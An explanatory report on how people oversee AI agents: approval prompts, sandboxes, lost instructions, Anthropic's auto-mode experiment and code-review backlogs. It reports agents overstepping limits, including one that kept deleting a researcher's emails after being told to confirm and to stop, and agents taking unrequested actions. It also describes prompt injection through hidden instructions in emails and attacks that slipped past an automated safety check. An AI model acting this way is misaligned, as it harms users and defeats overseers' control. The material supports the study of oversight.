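EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026) reports that Claude Duet may not trade securities or move money between accounts, even with the user's approval. A ban is less convenient than an approval step, but it protects users who might approve a transfer because they are tired or have misunderstood the request. It also helps against hidden instructions in emails and web pages, which Anthropic warns can be used to manipulate an agent. Such an instruction could lead the agent to request a transfer that looks reasonable to the user.

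The products also differ in how much of the assistant's work a person can see. A Dot's owner can open its cloud computer at any time and watch it work. During the preview, Duet's users could not yet watch or take over its browser, so they had to judge it by its requests and finished work.

The descriptions of Spark and Muse are more general. According to Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI*, Google says that Spark asks before spending money or sending email, and Meta says that Muse can come back to the user for decisions instead of completing the action itself. The term "high-stakes" is open to interpretation. For example, accepting a calendar invitation costs nothing and sends no email that the user wrote, but it could commit a small firm to a day's work. All these rules describe what the companies intend, but they don't show how often an agent fails to ask when it should.

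A user's permission may also not be enough for an assistant to act on a website. Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace and called it an unauthorised agent. It objected to how Muse identified itself and handled customers' credentials. Meta disputed the security concerns. Shivam points out that booking one flight can require several kinds of access: to log in to the airline's website, to pay, and to accept terms for the user.

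### What happens when nobody answers

An agent that works at night will often ask for approval while its owner is asleep. The designer has to decide how long the request should stay open and what happens if it expires unanswered.

Grok Bot, a rival agent from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has unusually specific rules for this. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* explains that an approval request arising from a chat stays open until the user responds to it or sends a new message, unless the user changes the review settings. A request arising from background work expires after 30 minutes, and the bot does not carry out the action. If Grok Bot handled the supplier's message and asked at 2:12 for approval to change the calendar, the request would expire at 2:42, and the manager would find it marked "Expired" in the morning. The bot would not have changed the calendar without approval, but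 the supplier would still be waiting.

If a user asks for an email in the chat, the bot can send it from its own address as soon as an automatic check allows it. An email that the bot writes because of a timer or an incoming message waits as a draft until the user presses "Send". This distinction makes sense because a user who asks for an email has at least decided that there should be one, while nobody has decided that about an email the bot starts on its own, such as a reply to a supplier.

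The permission prompt offers three main answers: "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny". "Always allow" saves a rule that lets similar actions run automatically in future, unless the automatic check finds another reason to stop them. This moves the user from being in the loop to being on the loop for all of those actions. A manager annoyed by the tenth request of the morning has good reason to choose it, but the rule stays in force afterwards. Because saved rules persist while websites and tools change, xAI recommends keeping them narrow and advises users to review their connected apps and active routines regularly.

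If a user saves a payment card in the bot's vault, the bot can fill it in at a checkout without separate approval. xAI therefore tells users who want to approve every payment not to save a card. Someone who saves one for convenience may not realise that this also removes an approval step.

### When the agent hands over to a stranger

An agent that gets stuck usually has to return to its owner. Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, drawing on Reuters' account of internal posts, describes a different arrangement that Meta tested for phone calls. Muse can call American businesses to book appointments, check whether a product is in stock or get quotes from contractors. Some calls failed for reasons that had little to do with the model's abilities. One employee said an insurance company repeatedly hung up when it recognised that an AI was calling.

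Meta gave half of its employees a "human concierge", which let Muse pass a request to a trained contractor who made the phone call. In an internal post, a Meta vice-president reported that human callers succeeded in 95 to 98 per cent of the company's own tests, and that the AI alone succeeded less often. The figure measures whether people can make phone calls more than whether Muse hands over the right ones.

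The arrangement spares the owner an interruption but gives someone else access to the owner's personal information, since a call to a clinic or an insurer may require a date of birth, a policy number or the reason for an appointment. Employees worried that a software fault could pass on more information than the caller needed, and one reported that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call. Meta said feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and it would release the feature only when it was ready and with proper disclosures.

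Google had used similar human help years earlier for Duplex, a system that phoned restaurants and other businesses. In 2019 Google told the *New York Times* that a person started about a quarter of the calls, and that a person had to intervene in 15 per cent of the calls the AI started. Together these figures imply that call-centre workers were involved in roughly 36 of every 100 calls, even though Duplex handled only a few narrow tasks. Some customers may have thought that software was handling the whole booking.

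### How a standing instruction gets lost

Suppose the manager tells the assistant on Monday, "Never agree to a new delivery date without asking me." By Thursday night the assistant has handled 150 messages. Whether the assistant still follows the instruction depends on whether the software has kept the instruction in the model's context window and how well the model uses it there.

The instruction may be missing because the run started in a new session. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, written for users of the company's Hermes agent, compares two kinds of timer. One continues the existing conversation, and the other starts a fresh session each time, without Monday's conversation. OpenClaw has an optional setting that also starts each timed run without the conversation history, and another that loads only one short instruction file at startup. Runs with both settings on would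 include a rule from that file but not one that the manager had typed only in the chat.

Continuing the same conversation causes a different problem, because the window eventually fills up. The software then has to trim old messages or replace them with a summary, which developers call compaction. A summary of four days of mail might say that the manager "prefers to be consulted about deliveries", which leaves out the word "never" and the requirement to ask first. Trimming the oldest messages is even riskier, because people tend to give their standing instructions at the start.

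The instruction can also lose its effect while it is still in the window. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes "context rot", a steady decline in a model's performance as its window fills, starting well before the limit. Larger windows therefore only postpone the problem. The manager cannot tell which of these has happened. The assistant may obey the instruction for three days, then accept a new date on the fourth in the same polite tone.

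Keeping a complete record helps with part of this. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), about the company's service for running agents, distinguishes the session from the model's context window. AI Central's *The Agentic Runtime* explains that the service keeps every event in a log that it can only add to, so software can recover old messages after shortening the text in the window. The manager's exact words stay in the log, but they affect Thursday's reply only if the software finds them and puts them back in the context window.

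### Limits outside the model

A firmer arrangement enforces the rule in a separate program, so it doesn't depend on the model's memory. When the model decides to accept the new date, it can only produce a request to the mail tool. The program receives the request, checks the rule for sending mail and holds the message for approval. It would do the same if the model had forgotten the instruction, misunderstood it or followed a hidden command in the supplier's email. Luo and colleagues' cooling software guaranteed its limits on settings in the same way, by never sending a value outside the permitted range.

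Companies already sell business agents with such limits. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, which does not cover Dots, the company's agents for organisations need human approval by default for any action that changes something, though the person who builds an agent can alter this. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) reports that Anthropic builds limits into its system because customers can't rely on somebody to review everything an agent does while it works alone.

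This works only if the agent cannot bypass the program that checks it. An agent that could write its own code and knew the mail password might log in to the mail server directly. Anthropic therefore runs the agent's code in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, that does not contain the passwords. When the agent uses an approved tool, a program outside the sandbox adds the password to the request. Customers can also restrict the sandbox to a list of permitted internet addresses. An agent that repairs failed software builds might need only two addresses, one for the code and one for the packages the code depends on.

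The protection has gaps. Anthropic keeps credentials separate only for certain kinds of tool connection, so customers have to check how the agent reaches any other service. Customers who host the sandbox themselves enforce the list of addresses with their own firewall, and a mistake in setting it up removes the limit even if the agent works correctly.

Simple outside limits are also crude. A program can easily hold every email, or every payment above $200, but it cannot recognise a message that agrees to a new delivery date, because that requires understanding the text. Grok Bot lets users write such rules in ordinary language, and a model judges whether an action matches them. This check runs separately from the user's conversation with the bot, but it can still misread a message. xAI warns that the check should not replace explicit approvals or limiting an agent's access to what it needs.

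The manager could follow that advice by letting the assistant read mail and save drafts but not send them. Even if the assistant forgot all its instructions, it could not accept a delivery on its own. However, the manager would have to press "send" on every routine reply, including the thirty or so that would have caused no trouble.

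## Coding agents: approving actions one at a time

Programmers who use coding agents know the chore of approving actions one at a time, like the manager who approves every reply. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read and change a project's code and run commands on the developer's computer. Most sessions start with a request, so a coding agent is often not an ambient system in the strict sense. But it can work alone for a long time after the request, and developers have answered so many permission prompts that there is now some evidence on how well people judge them.

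### What the developer sees

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a test fails. The agent reads several files, changes one, and then needs to install a missing package. It stops and shows the developer the command. The developer can approve it, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

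Developers usually get little information about the action they are asked to approve. Many tools show the old and new text together for a file change, but for a command, most products show only the command itself on one line. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks this design among the least informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py". This command looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script, so a developer has to read the script to know what they are approving.

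The same paper analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do (a few involved both). Users turned the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session.

Approval fatigue is when users who have seen many harmless requests start approving them without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways users avoid it. They can run the agent in a sandbox, which is safe but needs reconfiguring for each new capability, or turn off all permission prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

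### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used data from millions of interactions to examine how people's habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rose to over 40 per cent by about 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common, from 5 per cent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and the median turn took about 45 seconds.

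Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users are still paying attention to what the agent does.

The figures are also consistent with users paying less attention. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but one who has turned off the prompts can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise even if experienced users watched no more closely than before, or somewhat less closely. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted.

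Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. These figures do not show how many faults occurred without an interruption. The number of interventions also depends on how good the agent is. Among Anthropic's own staff, it fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

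*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. It identifies four kinds of oversight: setting controls beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative. They noticed trouble from cues such as an unusually long run. Most of their tasks were small, so they had less reason to watch. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

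A year later, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. How much freedom developers gave their agents depended far more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in their ratings, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1 per cent. Both readings of the February figures may therefore be right about different people, since an average over all experienced users can combine some who watch closely with others who have stopped looking.

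Even a user who is watching may be too late to prevent damage. Little is lost if the user stops an agent halfway through writing bad code, but a deleted file may be gone before anyone can react. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recalls a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

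### Why a 97 per cent approval rate proves little

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check called auto mode would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code. The check is an AI system that reviews each action before it runs and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change by reporting that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and suggests that many are clicking by reflex.

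The approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch dangerous requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 10 and approves 99 per cent, which is more than real users approve. A reviewer who approves 97 per cent refuses 30 requests, which may include all 10 dangerous ones or none of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most approval prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

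When Claude Code describes how it intends to do a task and asks for approval, users reject the plan 39 per cent of the time, 13 times the rate for single actions. This suggests that people are still willing to refuse when they can understand the proposal and have an opinion on it. But plans may be wrong more often than commands, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also assumed that the agent had followed its plan, without checking.

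Users' settings are better evidence that many have given up on approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands automatically. Many of these rules let the agent run, for instance, any Python program, which is close to letting it run anything.

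### The dangerous-command experiment

To measure how well people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic added one to each test session, so it knew which request was dangerous. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

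Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6 per cent) blocked the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
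| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. That is only about half a percentage point more than the check would have stopped alone, and the testers would have had to answer every prompt.

A second reviewer is most useful when they catch what the first one misses, and the testers did badly at this. They blocked nearly 15 per cent of the commands that the check also blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5 per cent) that it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have blocked about 16 of those 116. The commands that the check missed probably looked harmless to people as well.

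Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it may not be the only cause. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when the dangerous command appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start.

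Fatigue within a session explains only part of the failure, since about five testers in six approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. They may already have been in the habit of clicking through prompts from earlier work, or they may have read the command and not recognised the danger. The experiment recorded only their answers, so it cannot show which explanation is right. Showing fewer prompts might help people who are tired of reading them, but it would not help people who cannot tell what a command does.

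### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells the product it was testing and had a reason to want the approval prompts removed. It reports that business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more code changes ready for review. However, it published enough figures for readers to calculate the overlap between people and software, which shows that the human testers added almost nothing.

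The testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose customer database is at risk might read a prompt more carefully, and would know more about which commands were normal for the project. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The rate for developers at work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6 per cent.

A more serious gap is that the experiment did not measure false alarms. The score counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A check that catches 89 per cent stops about 9 of them. If it also stops 2 per cent of the harmless commands, a rate invented for this example, it raises about 20 false alarms, and roughly two in three of its blocks are mistakes. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a software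 company, included at least one block, but does not report how many of those blocks were justified.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3 per cent with manual approval and 2.4 per cent with auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, and if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower its percentage.

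The check also makes mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company in London, attacked it with synthetic examples designed to get past it. The check missed 12 per cent of them at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Ordinary work should contain far fewer deliberate attacks, so these figures are not estimates of how often the check fails in normal use.

### What developers report about their own work

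Two surveys by university researchers bear on whether people read permission requests more carefully in their own projects. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own care, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower, but the results still suggest that many developers read requests more carefully than the testers did.

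In the same survey, 77 per cent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention if the danger is visible in the request, but it gives little protection against a routine-looking command that runs a harmful script. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something different from what they expected.

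Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven kinds of action, from reading passwords to running destructive commands, and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61 per cent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent among the others, a difference small enough to be chance. A person who reads every line of the finished code can still miss a command that copied a password while the agent was working, because the code contains no record of it.

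In the survey, developers who gave their agents more freedom approved more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents.

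Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were also less careful than other developers with six of the seven kinds of action. This weakens the objection that Anthropic's testers failed because nothing was at stake. The survey relied on developers' own accounts and cannot establish causes, but it shows no sign that higher stakes lead people to read more prompts.

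### When bad requests are common

People did much better in Yan's preregistered experiment, which had no company funding. The 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and other errands. Eleven of the assistant's actions were necessary, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

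One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. They blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones, so the study also measured false alarms. They approved about 73 per cent of all requests, where a perfect reviewer would have approved 61 per cent. Much of the difference between their approval rate and the 97 per cent for Claude Code comes from the larger share of bad requests in this study rather than from greater vigilance.

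Several things could explain why these people caught four times as large a share of bad requests as Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the requests they saw were bad, and people generally miss rare signals more often than common ones. There were also only 18 prompts, and each described the action in ordinary words. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which factor mattered most. Some of the unrequested actions may also have been welcome. For example, 30 of the 34 people allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight.

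The mail assistant example shows why the catch rate matters. With the costs invented for that example, if the manager catches fewer than about 26 per cent of the wrong drafts, asking is never the best choice, however sure the agent is, and it should either send the reply or stay silent. The testers' 13.6 per cent is below that threshold, and the 59.6 per cent in Yan's experiment is well above it. A manager might do better than the testers because drafts are easier to read than shell commands, but the agent still has to ask a question that the manager can judge.

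### What is left once software answers the prompts

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps, although it had published safety figures only for Claude Code. When auto mode's check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for manual approval.

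Users now get fewer prompts, and a larger share of them should concern something risky. A second group in Yan's experiment worked under a similar arrangement. A model let 8 of the 18 actions through and passed the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 unrequested ones, so most of the prompts deserved a refusal. Participants still approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the people who judged all 18. Cutting the number of prompts evidently wasn't enough to make people stricter. The prompts described the actions in the same way for every group, and also explaining why the model had stopped an action might have worked better.

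People could instead set limits beforehand. Yan asked a third group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off the decision until the assistant was running. When the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. The share of unrequested activity this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that approved each action. Yan recruited some of the group later and without random assignment, but it is clear that people who are offered rules do not necessarily use them to decide in advance.

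Software could also learn the rules from users' past answers, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

Agents could ask for approval less often if they asked only before irreversible actions. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible. That would mean about 8 prompts per 1,000 actions, and people could correct the other actions after noticing a mistake. But the software would have to recognise irreversible actions reliably, and sorting actions by their consequences is hard. When Yan tested a classifier of this kind on the names and descriptions of 120 tools, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which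 requires them to notice without a prompt that a change is high-stakes.

People seem better able to answer questions about what they want. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupt it. Its most common reason for stopping is to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while only 11 per cent of stops are to get approval or confirmation. A developer who can't judge whether a command is safe may still know which of two designs suits the project. The high rejection rate for plans also suggests that people are better able to judge this kind of question.

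Someone still has to be present to answer these questions. Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and have code changes ready for review by morning. Its engineers don't approve or watch the individual actions, so their main check is reading the finished work.

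## Reviewing work when agents produce more than people can read

An agent can produce more work overnight than an engineer can read the next day. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects a company whose staff use agents for most kinds of work. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed ran for about six times as many hours as the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

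The ratio measures running time, not useful work. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each person and added up the running time of every agent and any helper agents it started, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. An agent that works on a wrong approach for an hour therefore adds an hour to the total, and one that splits a task among five helpers can add five hours for each hour that passes.

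Agents also spent much of their time waiting for people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that they spent about 80 per cent of session time waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, attributes 80 per cent of delays, rather than of session time, to waiting for a person. Neither figure proves that the staff were overloaded, because an agent also waits when its user is away.

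There is better evidence that managing agents has become a job in itself. Setting up, directing and supervising them took up 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22 per cent in spring 2026. In an April staff survey, 20 per cent said their work had changed from doing tasks to "managing Claudes", according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). One engineer compared it to looking after several children who all demand equal attention. Such remarks show that some people find the work a strain, but they don't show how many do. Staff also spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier, though Inc. Russia points out that part of the increase came from the company's growth.

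Anthropic is an unusual employer because it makes the agents and encourages their use. It has also been growing fast, so other changes could explain some of the results, and there was no second company to compare it with. According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not, and found that the adopters' code output rose sharply. But nobody assigned the engineers to the two groups, and those with ambitious projects had more reason to adopt agents.

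### What happened to code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period at a company that does not sell AI models. It follows 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking, and merging it adds the changes to the product. The company paid for AI tools and did not limit their use.

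Developers reached the target in the tenth month, when their average output was slightly more than double the early 2025 level. AI was probably not the only cause. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools. They don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

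The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of developers reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
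| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had read all these changes as closely as before, they would probably have commented on more of them, unless the code had become much better. Still, a silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer failed to read the code, because a careful reader with no objections may also approve without comment.

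The share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9 to 15 per cent, an increase of two thirds, although He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. Reviewers may have rejected more pull requests, or developers may have abandoned their agents' drafts more readily than code they had written themselves.

A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because that change broke something, so reverts are a more direct sign of trouble. If weaker review had let through much more bad code, reverts should have made up a larger share of pull requests. Their share fell slightly, so there was probably no sudden wave of changes bad enough to undo.

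A flat revert rate is much weaker evidence about the quality of review. Developers don't revert faults they haven't noticed, and they may repair the ones they do notice with a new change. Bug fixes per developer rose by an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They did find that developers opened more bug fixes than usual in the week after merging AI-written code, but new features increased by almost the same amount, so the developers may have just been busier.

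The revert rate could also have stayed flat for several reasons, which would lead a manager to opposite conclusions. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch. Human review may never have prevented many reverts. Or the company may have let its safest changes skip human review, in which case the same policy could fail with riskier ones. He et al. had no experiment that could separate these explanations. Reviewing also teaches people how their colleagues' code works, which they need to know when it breaks, and the revert rate doesn't measure this learning.

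### Why a little more work means a much longer wait

Suppose a reviewer can check six pieces of work an hour, at an average of ten minutes each, which is a realistic pace for an agent's output. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, gives an average of 2,400 words of output per turn. That takes ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute, a normal speed for ordinary prose, and code takes longer.

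If work arrives at random times and reviews vary in length, the average time from a piece's arrival to the end of its review is

*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*),

where *μ* is the number of pieces the reviewer can check per hour and *λ* is the number that arrive. This is the standard formula for the simplest kind of queue, with one reviewer who takes each piece in turn.

| Arrivals per hour | Average time until reviewed | Average number waiting or under review |
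|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 minutes | 1 |
| 5 | 1 hour | 5 |
| 5.7 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 19 |
| 5.9 | 10 hours | 59 |

Going from 5 to 5.7 arrivals adds 14 per cent to the work but more than triples the time. The reviewer is busy for most of the day in both cases, but has less spare time to catch up at the higher rate. If three extra pieces arrive together, a reviewer with room for one more an hour needs about three hours to clear them. A reviewer with room for only 0.3 more an hour needs about ten, and by then another cluster has usually arrived.

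A reviewer who can check six pieces of work an hour can't stay caught up if six or more arrive each hour. If arrivals double from five to ten an hour, as they might after a company gives everyone agents, the backlog grows by four pieces an hour, or 32 in an eight-hour day.

On real teams, the wait can be shorter than the formula predicts if several reviewers share one queue and help each other out, or longer if the agents all work overnight and deliver everything at eight in the morning. Either way, it rises steeply as reviewers approach full capacity.

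The records of He and colleagues show such a wait. Before the volume rose, nine in ten pull requests that received a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved change. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The same figure for all pull requests peaked near 66 hours, then fell because the company sent fewer through careful human review.

An interactive coding agent stops after each turn until its user replies, so the number of pieces of work waiting for review can't exceed the number of sessions the user has open. A mail assistant that starts whenever a message arrives has no such limit, and it could add forty drafts tonight even if its user hasn't read yesterday's. Its designer could set a limit, for example by having the assistant stop drafting routine replies when twenty are already waiting.

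### Skimming, sampling and delegating

A reviewer who receives 5.7 pieces of work an hour can shorten the queue without slowing the agents down, but only by giving some of it less human attention. The table applies the same formula to three ways of doing this.

| What the reviewer does | Average time until reviewed | What gets less attention |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything for ten minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | Nothing |
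| Skims, at eight minutes each | 33 minutes | Every piece |
| Reads a random two thirds | 27 minutes | The third that nobody reads |
| Leaves half to an AI reviewer | 19 minutes | The half that no person reads |

Reviewers are tempted to skim because taking two minutes off each review cuts the wait by almost three hours. They see the benefit the same day but may never learn of a mistake they would have caught in those two minutes. Months of good results add to the temptation, but a professor at Drexel University warns in Inc. Russia that employees still have to step in and take the blame when the system fails. Habitual skimming encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

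Unlike skimming, random sampling lets reviewers estimate how many mistakes they are missing. If they read 100 pieces picked at random and find serious mistakes in two, about 2 per cent of the unread pieces probably contain serious mistakes too. Reading the pieces that look risky may catch more mistakes, but it gives no such estimate. Neither method reveals mistakes that the reviewer can't recognise.

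The company that He and colleagues studied relied mostly on delegation. This may be no worse than human review, since software caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's test of permission prompts. But the AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code, and He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools. They advise companies to decide beforehand which changes may skip human review, set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and track the code that nobody reads.

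A company could also hire more reviewers, though the companies that use agents most may be hiring fewer people. At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent of technical hires. Interviews at 58 companies in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Junior developers can't immediately replace experienced reviewers, as research finds that the ability to check and debug AI output is concentrated among experienced developers. But developers gain that experience by starting in junior jobs, so a company that hires few juniors now may find it harder to review its agents' work later.

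### Who decides what to build and how

A reviewer might save time by checking the main decisions and leaving the details to tests. In the expertise study, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each Claude Code session and credit each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 per cent of planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only about 20 per cent of execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

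An accountant may know exactly which rules a program must follow to reconcile two sets of accounts without being able to write the program. They can test it on last month's accounts and see whether it handles an awkward case correctly, but they probably wouldn't notice if it also stored a password where others could read it.

The agent wrote more for users who knew more about their task. After each instruction, it produced about 3,200 words for users whom the model rated as experts and 600 for novices. At 240 words a minute, that takes experts about 13 minutes to read and novices two and a half. Experts are best able to judge the work, but this volume also makes them the most likely to fall behind on reviewing it.

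Knowledge of the subject seems to help. Verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, occurred in 15 per cent of novices' sessions and 28 to 33 per cent of sessions by users at intermediate level or above. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4 per cent of novices' and 15 per cent of experts' still ended in verified success. However, the model classified users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went badly for other reasons could have made its user look less expert.

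The 70 per cent figure has a similar weakness. When an agent recommends an approach and the user replies "yes, do that", the user has made the decision in one sense, but the agent supplied the answer. A transcript can't show what the user would have chosen if the agent had recommended something else, so finding out requires varying the recommendation.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 professionals in causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) for *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an experiment that Anthropic published on 27 October 2026. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that had tried out an advisory programme for farms. The analysts had to estimate how well the programme worked and recommend whether to expand or end it.

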